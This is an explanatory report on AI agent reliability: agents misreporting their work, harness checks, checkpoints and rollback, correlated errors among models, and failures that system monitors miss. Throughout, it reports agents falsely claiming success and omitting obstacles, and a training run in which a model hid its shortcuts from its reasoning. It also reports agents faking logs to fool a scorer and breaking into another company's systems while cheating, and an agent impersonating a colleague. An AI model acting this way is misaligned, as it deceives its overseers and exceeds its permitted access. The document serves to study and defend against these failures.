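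These agents left some failures unreported but never reported a failure when they had succeeded. A user can therefore act on an admission of failure without much further checking and focus on verifying claims of success. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only 61 reports. A model trained to be very cautious might well report failure when it had succeeded.

The overall rate, 9 in 61 (about 15%), is well below the rates for file reviews and everyday programming. The three studies counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that these agents were more honest. The AgentSWE figure covers reports that said the work was complete when the evidence showed otherwise, whereas Yang and colleagues would also count a wrong total in an otherwise accurate report.

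The agents they built were less reliable. In 13 of the 33 delivered additions to existing products, the finished agent reported outcomes that conflicted with its own logs or stored data. Even a customer who checks the builder's report carefully may receive a product that keeps misreporting its own work.

### How training can change the signal

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false claims. One is that a grader during training sees only the final report, so a convincing summary earns the same reward as finished work, and an honest report of partial work may earn less. The other is that the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training therefore never rewarded doing the work over claiming to have done it, and the model's reports differed from its work only on longer, more tedious tasks.

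The explanations point to different remedies. If graders are being fooled, they need to see the log as well as the report. If the training tasks were too easy, developers need to add tasks that the model is unlikely to finish. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, and both could be partly right.

There is some evidence for the first. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its 2025 model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 205 of 219 incomplete file reviews (94%). They might have done even worse without that training. A model may also learn to report that a task is impossible without learning to report that it skipped part of a possible one.

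An update can improve an agent's actions but make its reports worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these testers did not have its last-minute improvements.

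OpenAI doesn't attribute the omissions to a particular change in training, so this is weak evidence about what caused them. But it means anyone who has measured how reliably an agent reports its problems should measure it again after an update, even if the new model does better on most other tests.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

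*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in how often it mentioned them in the first run.

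Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to all of them. It would then have hidden about 11 of 100 at the start and 46 of 126 at the end. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

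The same could happen to final reports. If developers penalise only false claims, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving the subject out, as Grok-4.6 mostly did in the file reviews, or by hedging everything. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest grading the report separately from the work and testing the grader on overstated, accurate and overly cautious versions of the same report. A good grader should give the accurate version the best mark. They also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

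Comparing reports with logs works only if the logs are genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

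## Adding checks that can stop an AI agent

An agent that misreports its own work shouldn't decide alone whether to carry on. Engineers can treat the model as an unreliable component and let the harness check its results, withhold bad ones and halt the run. But many checks now in use leave the final decision to the model.

### A count that cannot be right

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a November 2026 paper by Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, is about online services that return a success code with a wrong number. The researchers sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.

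To find out what agents do with such numbers, they built a catalogue of 400 synthetic records and asked agents how many matched two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a total, so an agent couldn't inspect the records. In the faulty runs, the server applied one of six faults to every call, such as ignoring the last condition or reporting at most five matches. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each did 36 tasks twice under each fault and twice without any.

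Nothing in a faulty reply looks wrong, so the harness has to send extra queries. Suppose an agent asks for samples that are human and from the liver, and the catalogue returns 120. SilentGuard, the researchers' harness, then asks for human samples that are not from the liver, and for all human samples. If the service works, the counts must satisfy

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human)

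Counts of 45, 75 and 120 would pass because the first two add up to the third. If the catalogue returns 120 all three times, the first two add up to 240, so the catalogue did not apply the liver filter. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, so a question with three conditions takes six extra queries.

When the counts don't add up, SilentGuard resends the original query once. If the new result also fails the check, the harness removes the number from the reply and tells the agent to try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined. The harness accepts a count only from a query that passed the check and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run, so the agent can't substitute an easier question. After rejecting two unverified answers, the harness answers that the count cannot be determined.

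### Warnings that agents ignore

The researchers compared this with gentler ways of using the same check:

| What the harness does | Wrong answers in faulty runs | Range across the seven models | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

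The agents noticed the warnings but still gave the number, much as a model does when its training rewards guessing over abstaining. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in healthy runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Letting the agents abstain helped only when combined with the check. When a prompt urged caution and allowed abstention but there was no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

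Dip and colleagues also asked another language model to judge each result. They varied whether the judge received the results of the extra queries and whether the harness acted on the judge's verdict. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| | The judge only advises | The harness blocks rejected results |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

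Only the combination worked. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but when it could only advise, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs. Hiding the failed count also mattered. In a version of the harness that accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, because agents often kept querying until another query passed.

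More capable models also gave wrong counts. Without a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna did so in 70.2% of faulty runs on average, and Sol was the worst at 89.4%. With a warning, Sol's rate fell to 11.3%, but Luna's rose slightly to 63.2%. With SilentGuard, the average fell to 0.5%. When the models were told to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers to healthy tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to give a count.

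### What the count check costs and misses

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by not answering. In faulty runs it left 95.8% of questions unanswered, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the lost correct answers involved a fault that broke only the "not" queries, so the check rejected an original count that was right.

Withholding the answer loses 14 correct answers per 100 faulty runs but avoids about 72 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Most uses of a count easily meet that condition.

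A more ambitious version of the harness recalculated the count by another route, and got 57.3% right and only 3.0% wrong on the original six faults. The researchers then wrote six new fault types and tested the harness alone on 216 queries:

| | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Automatic repair labelled 49 of its wrong counts as verified, which is worse than having no check, since a user has even less reason to doubt them. SilentGuard's 53 wrong counts all came from faults that keep the equation true. For example, if a service treats "batch_1" as also matching "batch_10", and "not batch_1" excludes both, the counts still add up. When the researchers made the catalogue return false but consistent results, the check caught at most 2.8% of the wrong counts. The harness would need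 another source of data to catch the rest.

The check can also raise false alarms. If some records list no organ, a database may leave them out of both "liver" and "not liver", and a healthy service will fail the check.

To test agents on real databases, Dip and colleagues gave them documentation for nine public services with one filter name changed. Without a check, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. A much simpler check did just as well on its own. It compared each filter name with the service's published list and returned an error for unknown names, which the agent could read and use to correct its query. The services could also reject unknown filters themselves, which would remove the need for extra queries to detect this fault.

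### Checks on actions and finished work

Most of what agents do can't be checked by comparing counts, but a harness can often test a condition after each action. For instance, after an agent books a flight, the harness can look up the reservation in the airline's database. It can also check whether the agent was authorized to take an action.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against changing user accounts would have stopped it before the renaming, and a limit on turns without progress would have stopped it soon after it sent the question. Both rules take a few lines of code, but someone has to think of them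 beforehand.

Tests of the finished work don't depend on anticipating every wrong step. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 82 engineering tasks with 640 requirements, and a program checks each requirement by inspecting the files. Because a language model wrote the tests, the researchers validated them. A correct solution had to pass, the untouched files had to fail, and a solution that did the steps in the wrong order had to fail at the expected requirement. An agent can't easily fool such tests with a false report, but they run only after the work is done, and they miss any problem nobody wrote a test for, such as security holes in code that passed its functional tests.

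A second model can look for problems that nobody listed in advance. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The annotations suggest that an independent judge who read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, compared with 43% for rechecking the agent's beliefs against its environment and 21% for tests. These figures are estimates, because nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place.

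Judges also raise false alarms. The judge in the SilentGuard experiments flagged 13.9% of healthy runs. Zhuang and colleagues tried a model that reviewed every action and rejected those it classified as unsafe. Agents based on GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks when this reviewer was added.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The harness can also run the task several times and compare the results. Engineers have long done this with separately written versions of the same program, a method called N-version programming. The system can take a majority vote or stop when the versions disagree. Swedish railway engineers chose to stop, turning signals red if two programs gave different results. This check fails only when both programs make the same mistake.

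Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how often that happens. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on the same million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126.

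Some shared bugs came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Every shared bug in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the students could not simply have learned the mistake from the same teacher. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

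In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Many contained the same error, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference.

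Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. The worst group of three failed on 419 cases, probably because at least two of its members shared the circle bug.

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) explains why programs developed separately don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both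 would fail on only one in a million.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A model that judges another model's answers also tends to approve wrong answers it would have given itself. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

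In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

Repeated runs of one model are more alike still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two runs had a correlation of about 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different ones. When errors of equal size have correlation r, averaging n estimates multiplies their variance by

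r + (1 − r) ÷ n

The factor never falls below r, however many runs we add. When r is 0.91, adding runs reduces the typical error by at most 5%, and when r is 0.59, by at most 23%. Disagreement between runs is still a good reason to stop, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Littlewood and Rushby derive an upper limit on the probability that a complex system and a very simple one both fail. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has a shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut down the reactor. Let a be the probability that the complex system fails when needed, and b the probability that the simple one has any design flaw. In the worst case, a flawed simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Both then fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is flawed. For given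 values of a and b, the flaw doesn't make the complex system more likely to fail on a particular occasion, so the probability that both fail is at most a × b.

Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in 1% of tasks, and engineers estimate a 5% chance that the code limiting its payments has a flaw. If both estimates are right, the harness lets through a forbidden payment in at most one task in 2,000. This reasoning requires a check that could plausibly be perfect, such as a payment limit written in a few lines of code. It doesn't work for a second language model or a check with known gaps.

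### A task with 100 steps

Even a good check leaves many failures in a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, and any error that remains spoils the result. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The other 63.4% of runs produce a wrong result, and without a check nobody gets a warning.

If a check after each step catches 90% of errors, raises no false alarms and halts the run when it finds one, each step has a 0.9% chance of causing a halt. Then 0.991¹⁰⁰, or 40.5%, of runs reach the end. Since 36.6% of all runs are correct, only 3.9% finish with an undetected error, and the remaining 59.5% halt.

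The harness can instead return to the state before the bad step and let the agent try again. If each attempt is independent, the agent finishes correctly in (0.99 ÷ 0.991)¹⁰⁰, or 90.4%, of runs and repeats less than one step per run on average.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong without warning | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| Halt at each alarm | 36.6% | 3.9% | 59.5% |
| Retry, with independent attempts | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0% |
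| Retry, but 60% of caught errors always recur | 52.5% | 5.6% | 41.9% |

Retrying after an alarm, instead of halting, raises the share of runs that end wrong without warning from 3.9% to 9.6%. The share rises because retries let more runs finish, though a finished run is equally likely to be wrong under both policies. When alarms halt the run, 40.5% of runs finish, and the 3.9% that end wrong are 9.6% of those. If an unsignalled failure would be very harmful, halting and asking a person may still be the better choice.

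Retries do make false alarms much less harmful. If the check also rejects 1% of good steps, only 13% of runs finish correctly when every alarm ends the run. With retries, about 90% still do, provided that the same false alarm doesn't keep recurring.

The last row of the table is probably closer to reality for agents. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. The harness should limit retries and then halt, as with an ordinary program that fails again on the same request.

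The calculation also holds only if the check catches an error at the step where it happens. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and two-thirds of the run went by before the failure showed. By then the latest checkpoint would contain the error, so the harness has to keep older ones.

### Going back to a good checkpoint

A checkpoint for an agent has to include both the conversation, which holds the model's beliefs and plans, and the files the agent has been changing. AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, saves both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

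With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of the 82 tasks completed from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

An incomplete rewind can be worse than none. If the harness restores only the conversation, the agent loses its record of the changes it made, but the files stay changed. Without a note about the mistake, the agent may well repeat it.

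One task was to repair a program for astronomical images and catalogue some test files, including six that were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. With the wrong setting, the cataloguing tool overwrote those six with valid images. An agent that carried on after this couldn't recreate the original contents, while one that started from scratch after each failure got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept its repairs, changed the setting and finished the task.

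The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also gave the agent another chance at 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly. It completed 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

AgentRewind also had help that many real tasks lack. After each submission on the 82 tasks, the test program reported the first requirement the agent had not met. Agents recover much less well when they have to diagnose the problem themselves. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents responded to a problem in 34 cases but never fully removed the error. They typically made a new plan based on the same false belief.

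### Actions that a checkpoint can't undo

AgentRewind restores one folder of files but can't recall an email or a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any form of rollback, and even fewer with ways to reverse outside actions such as payments.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can be dangerous if the harness doesn't account for actions the agent has already taken outside the system. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent pays, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. Banks normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, so the bank treats the request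 as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

The same thing can happen by accident. In one SilentGuard experiment, a harness that sent every call twice repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run. The harness should therefore create the reference number itself and store it outside the checkpoint. This may not be enough, because the model may word the request differently on the second attempt, as Wang and colleagues point out. A safer harness also keeps its own list of completed payments and checks it before sending another.

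How much protection an action needs depends on how easily someone can reverse it:

| Action | What the harness can do |
|---|---|
| Editing a file | Save a copy first and restore it |
| Sending an email or a payment | Hold it in a queue until the checks pass |
| Booking a refundable ticket | Record the booking so that it can cancel it later |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer's data | Ask a person first |

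Holding actions back is usually the best of these where the task allows it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which queuing outside actions reduced irreversible mistakes. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to whole tasks, which commit only if all the required conditions hold, like a transfer in a bank's database. *Cordon* (2026), a system that holds back an agent's actions this way, took a median of only 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a failed run. In some tasks, though, the agent can't hold actions back, for example because it needs the reply to an email before it can take the next step.

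Once an action has gone out, the harness can only compensate for it, for example by cancelling a plane ticket. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as restoring a checkpoint and also running a compensating action for each completed outside action, where one exists. Compensation rarely undoes everything, since the airline may keep a fee or a customer may already have read a wrong email. A compensating action can also fail, so the harness has to check that the cancellation went through. It makes sense to put the actions that are hardest to reverse last, after as many checks as possible.

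### Handing over after a halt

A person or program that takes over a halted task needs to know that it halted, which check failed, where the last good checkpoint is, and which outside actions remain in effect. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent: it renamed the account and messaged the wrong colleague. The account still had the wrong name when the run ended. A handover that listed those two changes would have let someone correct them in a few minutes.

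The harness should write this message from its own records, since the agent may leave things out. It must also avoid inventing a result. Wang and colleagues searched 58 publicly available failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents, and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The agents had stopped with a clear error, but a few lines of ordinary code in the harness turned it into an unsignalled failure. A harness can prevent this by reporting the status separately from the answer and leaving the answer empty when the run has halted.

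## Watching a running system for failures its monitors miss

The checks in a harness can halt an agent only if they detect the problem. Operators therefore also run monitors, programs that watch a system from outside and alert someone when it fails. If a monitor also misses the failure, the people who rely on it keep believing the system works.

### Healthy to the monitor, broken for the user

The simplest monitors listen for heartbeats, short messages that a server sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the monitor reported no problem while customers' programs were having trouble. They say a system has a gray failure when at least one program that uses it detects a problem and the monitor does not. In their experience, gray failures caused most cloud incidents.

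*Gray failure* (2017) describes virtual machines that had severe network problems. The monitor kept receiving their heartbeats because a helper program on the same physical computer collected them without using the broken network, so nobody repaired anything until a customer complained.

A server can also answer heartbeats when it can't do its job. This happened to ZooKeeper, the coordination service, which keeps copies of some shared data on several servers and has one of them, the leader, handle all changes. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, traced the outage to a few lines of code:

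1. A program like ZooKeeper runs many threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. One thread in the leader locked a piece of data so that no other thread could change it, and began writing it out.
2. Because of a brief network problem, the write hung. The thread kept the lock while it waited.
3. Clients' requests to change data got stuck and timed out. Requests to read data still worked.
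4. The leader's other threads ran normally. It went on exchanging heartbeats with the other servers, so they didn't replace it. When the engineer on call sent the health query "RUOK", it replied "IMOK".

The leader's logs held few clues, and restarting the leader helped only briefly. The thread could have avoided the problem by copying the data while holding the lock and writing out the copy after releasing it.

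Lou and colleagues examined 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five widely used server programs. In 48, some function was stuck but the program could still answer heartbeats. Another 17 made an operation extremely slow, and 15 lost data, corrupted it or gave wrong results without an alarm. The median diagnosis took more than six days. The researchers left out complete crashes, so these figures don't show how common partial failures are.

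Better monitors observe real work, because the programs that use a server are often the first to run into its problems. But these programs tend to retry or use an old result without reporting anything. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, built a tool called Panorama that makes them report the errors as well as handle them. It detected all 15 gray failures that the researchers reproduced, each in under seven seconds. Other detectors found only one, after 86 seconds. Panorama combines reports from several programs, because a single program with a faulty connection could otherwise make a healthy server look broken.

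Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen, a tool that puts checks inside the server. It picks out operations that are likely to fail, such as writing to a disk, and regularly runs harmless imitations of them. If the real write hangs, the imitation probably hangs too. OmegaGen's checks caught 20 of 22 reproduced failures, compared with 11 for the best handwritten detector. They are less useful for catching wrong results, because a program can recognise those only if someone has specified the right ones.

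### Hardware that slows down

Hardware can also keep working at a small fraction of its normal speed, which engineers call a fail-slow fault. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports of such faults from 14 institutions. In one, a network card dropped from a billion bits per second to about a thousand and slowed a cluster of 100 machines.

A single card can do this because each machine has room for only a few tasks. Tasks on healthy machines keep their places while they wait for data from the slow one, until there is no room for new jobs. In an experiment, some of the same researchers reduced a 30-machine cluster from 170 jobs an hour to one job an hour within four hours. The software looked for slow tasks by comparing them with one another, but all the tasks that read from the slow machine were equally late, so none of them stood out.

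Many of these faults begin with errors that the hardware corrects. Memory repairs flipped bits, disks retry failed reads, and network software resends lost data. These repairs take little time while errors are rare, but when errors become frequent, the device spends so much time on repairs that preventing a content failure causes a timing failure. Gunawi and colleagues suggest that devices raise an explicit error once repairs far exceed the expected rate.

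Engineers took weeks or months to find the cause in 41% of the incidents and days or less in 22%. The reports gave no time for the rest. Sometimes the cause was in another part of the machine room. When one fan stopped, for example, others sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. The reports are anecdotes from people who remembered the incidents, so they can't show how often hardware becomes slow.

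Most systems handle a stopped machine well, so shutting down a slow one can help if the cause lies in that machine and the others can take on its work. One institution shuts machines down when their temperature or voltage nears its limit, on the principle that "a dead node is better than a slow node". But if vibration is slowing the disks, a replacement disk will be slow too. In Azure, a monitor removed an overloaded storage server that kept crashing. Its work moved to the remaining servers, and more of them became overloaded and crashed, until the failure spread through the system.

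Spare equipment can make slow or unreliable parts more troublesome. Suppose a request sends m messages, each through one of n network switches chosen at random, and one switch loses some of its messages without stopping. The chance that the request uses that switch is

1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵐ

A network would route around a switch that stopped completely, but it can keep using one that is faulty and still running. In a network with 10 switches, a request that sends 20 messages, each through a randomly chosen switch, has an 88% chance of meeting a particular faulty switch. With 20 switches the chance falls to 64%, but twice as many switches can go wrong. If such faults are rare, doubling the number of switches raises the share of requests that meet a faulty one by nearly half.

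### Helland's objection to fail-fast

Pat Helland, a database designer at Salesforce, argued in a 2021 ACM Queue column that fail-fast, when applied to whole servers, works less well in the cloud. In the approach he criticises, a supervising server checks the health of the others and removes any that don't answer in time. This worked well when a company owned its servers and had a network with plenty of spare capacity, because a healthy server nearly always answered promptly.

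In the cloud, a server shares its hardware and network with other customers' work, so time limits are less reliable for detecting failures. A faulty server may run at less than 1% of its normal speed and still answer the health check, delaying everyone who depends on it. Helland considers this kind of slowness much worse than a quick failure.

He proposes designing systems so that they don't need to decide quickly whether a server is healthy. If several servers hold copies of a product catalogue and one is slow to answer, a program can send the same request to another and use whichever answer arrives first. A slightly old catalogue is usually good enough. For writes, the system can wait for most of the copies to confirm instead of all. Amazon's Aurora database sends each log entry to six storage servers and treats it as safe once four have confirmed it.

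If each server is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, waiting for all six delays 5.9% of writes. Waiting for four delays a write only when at least three servers are slow, which happens about once in 50,000 writes. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a congested network can slow several servers together. Anyone who later consults four servers will still find the entry, since any two groups of four among the six have at least two servers in common.

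*Decoupled Transactions* (Helland, 2022) sketches an entire database along these lines as a thought experiment. Aurora itself still runs much of its work on one central server, which can be slow. Some systems also need exactly one server in charge. The file system HDFS, for example, can become corrupted if two servers both act as its primary, so it must determine which one is healthy. Helland doesn't claim to have a general solution.

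His proposal doesn't help with wrong answers, because the first answer to arrive may be wrong. It also isn't an argument against fail-fast programs, since a function that stops when it reads a corrupt balance is as useful in the cloud as anywhere else.

### Eight weeks with one AI agent system

Wu looked for similar failures in a personal assistant that had run on a single Mac since March 2026. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as compiling a daily digest, and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks of its code and settings.

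Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something was failing while all of these indicators showed a healthy system. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed or understood them. The table groups them by what hid the failure.

| What hid the failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the timetable |
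| The program discarded the error or its cause | 5 | The digest that failed with only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without it for five days |
| The system turned the error into believable output | 4 | A report on a crisis that never happened |
| The operating system or an app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded up long messages |

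The 13-hour failure began when the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file it named HEARTBEAT.md. The name looked ordinary, but the software running the agent treated any text in that file as an instruction to send a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The model then answered every message from the user with this acknowledgement, which another program removed before delivery, so the user received nothing.

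The 60-day failure was a backup that macOS had blocked for lack of permission. macOS also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. Wu now has these tools report "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The tests found almost none, partly because Wu's selection criteria excluded failures that a test caught promptly.

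### How an error message became a platform crisis

One nightly job summarised about 290 notes in two stages. A language model first extracted the main points from batches of notes, and a second request then asked for themes that connected them. On one night the job went wrong as follows:

1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character. The program crashed while writing a request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
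2. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this message to standard output, the channel that the calling script read for results. The script stored the message as though it were a summary of the notes.
4. The second stage received a collection of error messages and looked for a theme. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the company that hosts AI models.
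5. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

Ariane 5's main computer made much the same mistake when it used diagnostic data to steer. The rocket's wild movements made that failure obvious, whereas the digest looked like any other. Wu calls this kind of failure fail-plausible. In the 2004 vocabulary it is an unsignalled content failure, though the content can now be more convincing.

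Wu considers this class of failure specific to systems built on language models, but in one of his four examples an ordinary script hid the failure. When the model failed to write a weekly review, the script sent some leftover headings in its place and recorded that the model had succeeded. The user took weeks to notice. A model can hide a failure more convincingly, because it can write a coherent story around whatever text it receives.

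Wu's figures describe a single system. He and an AI model, Claude, operated it and classified the incidents, with no independent check. Claude also drafted the paper under his supervision. Wu concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study also can't include failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so the longest failure may have lasted more than 60 days. The individual chains of events are better evidence than the percentages, and Wu has published the code and the incident reports for others to check.

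### Making sure the alarm works

Wu stopped the sequence of events that had caused the false crisis by sending the logging function's messages to a separate error channel, which took one short instruction. In another incident, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. The harness should therefore mark alerts and remove them before assembling the model's input.

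Each program that passes on an error should include the original cause, which was missing from the "502" digest alert. In an agent, a vague error can also become input to the next model, which may make up the missing cause.

An alarm shouldn't depend on the system it watches. Wu's message gateway, which carried both alerts and ordinary messages, was once down for nine hours, and three safeguards failed. A filter for quiet hours suppressed the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but alerted nobody. A third program restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that it worked. Wu now sends alerts about the gateway by another route. The monitor needs watching too. An earlier one crashed and stayed off for a week, so the current one regularly updates a file, and an independent job checks the file's age.

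The only way to know that an alarm works is to cause the failure it is meant to detect. Wu did this for every new check, and one passed when it should have failed. The program that ran the checks was reading their code from the wrong field, so 67 of them had been running an empty instruction and passing for months. Gunawi and colleagues likewise recommend deliberately slowing hardware to see whether monitors give the right warning. In some of the incidents they report, monitors pointed to a healthy part of the system, and engineers spent their time debugging it.

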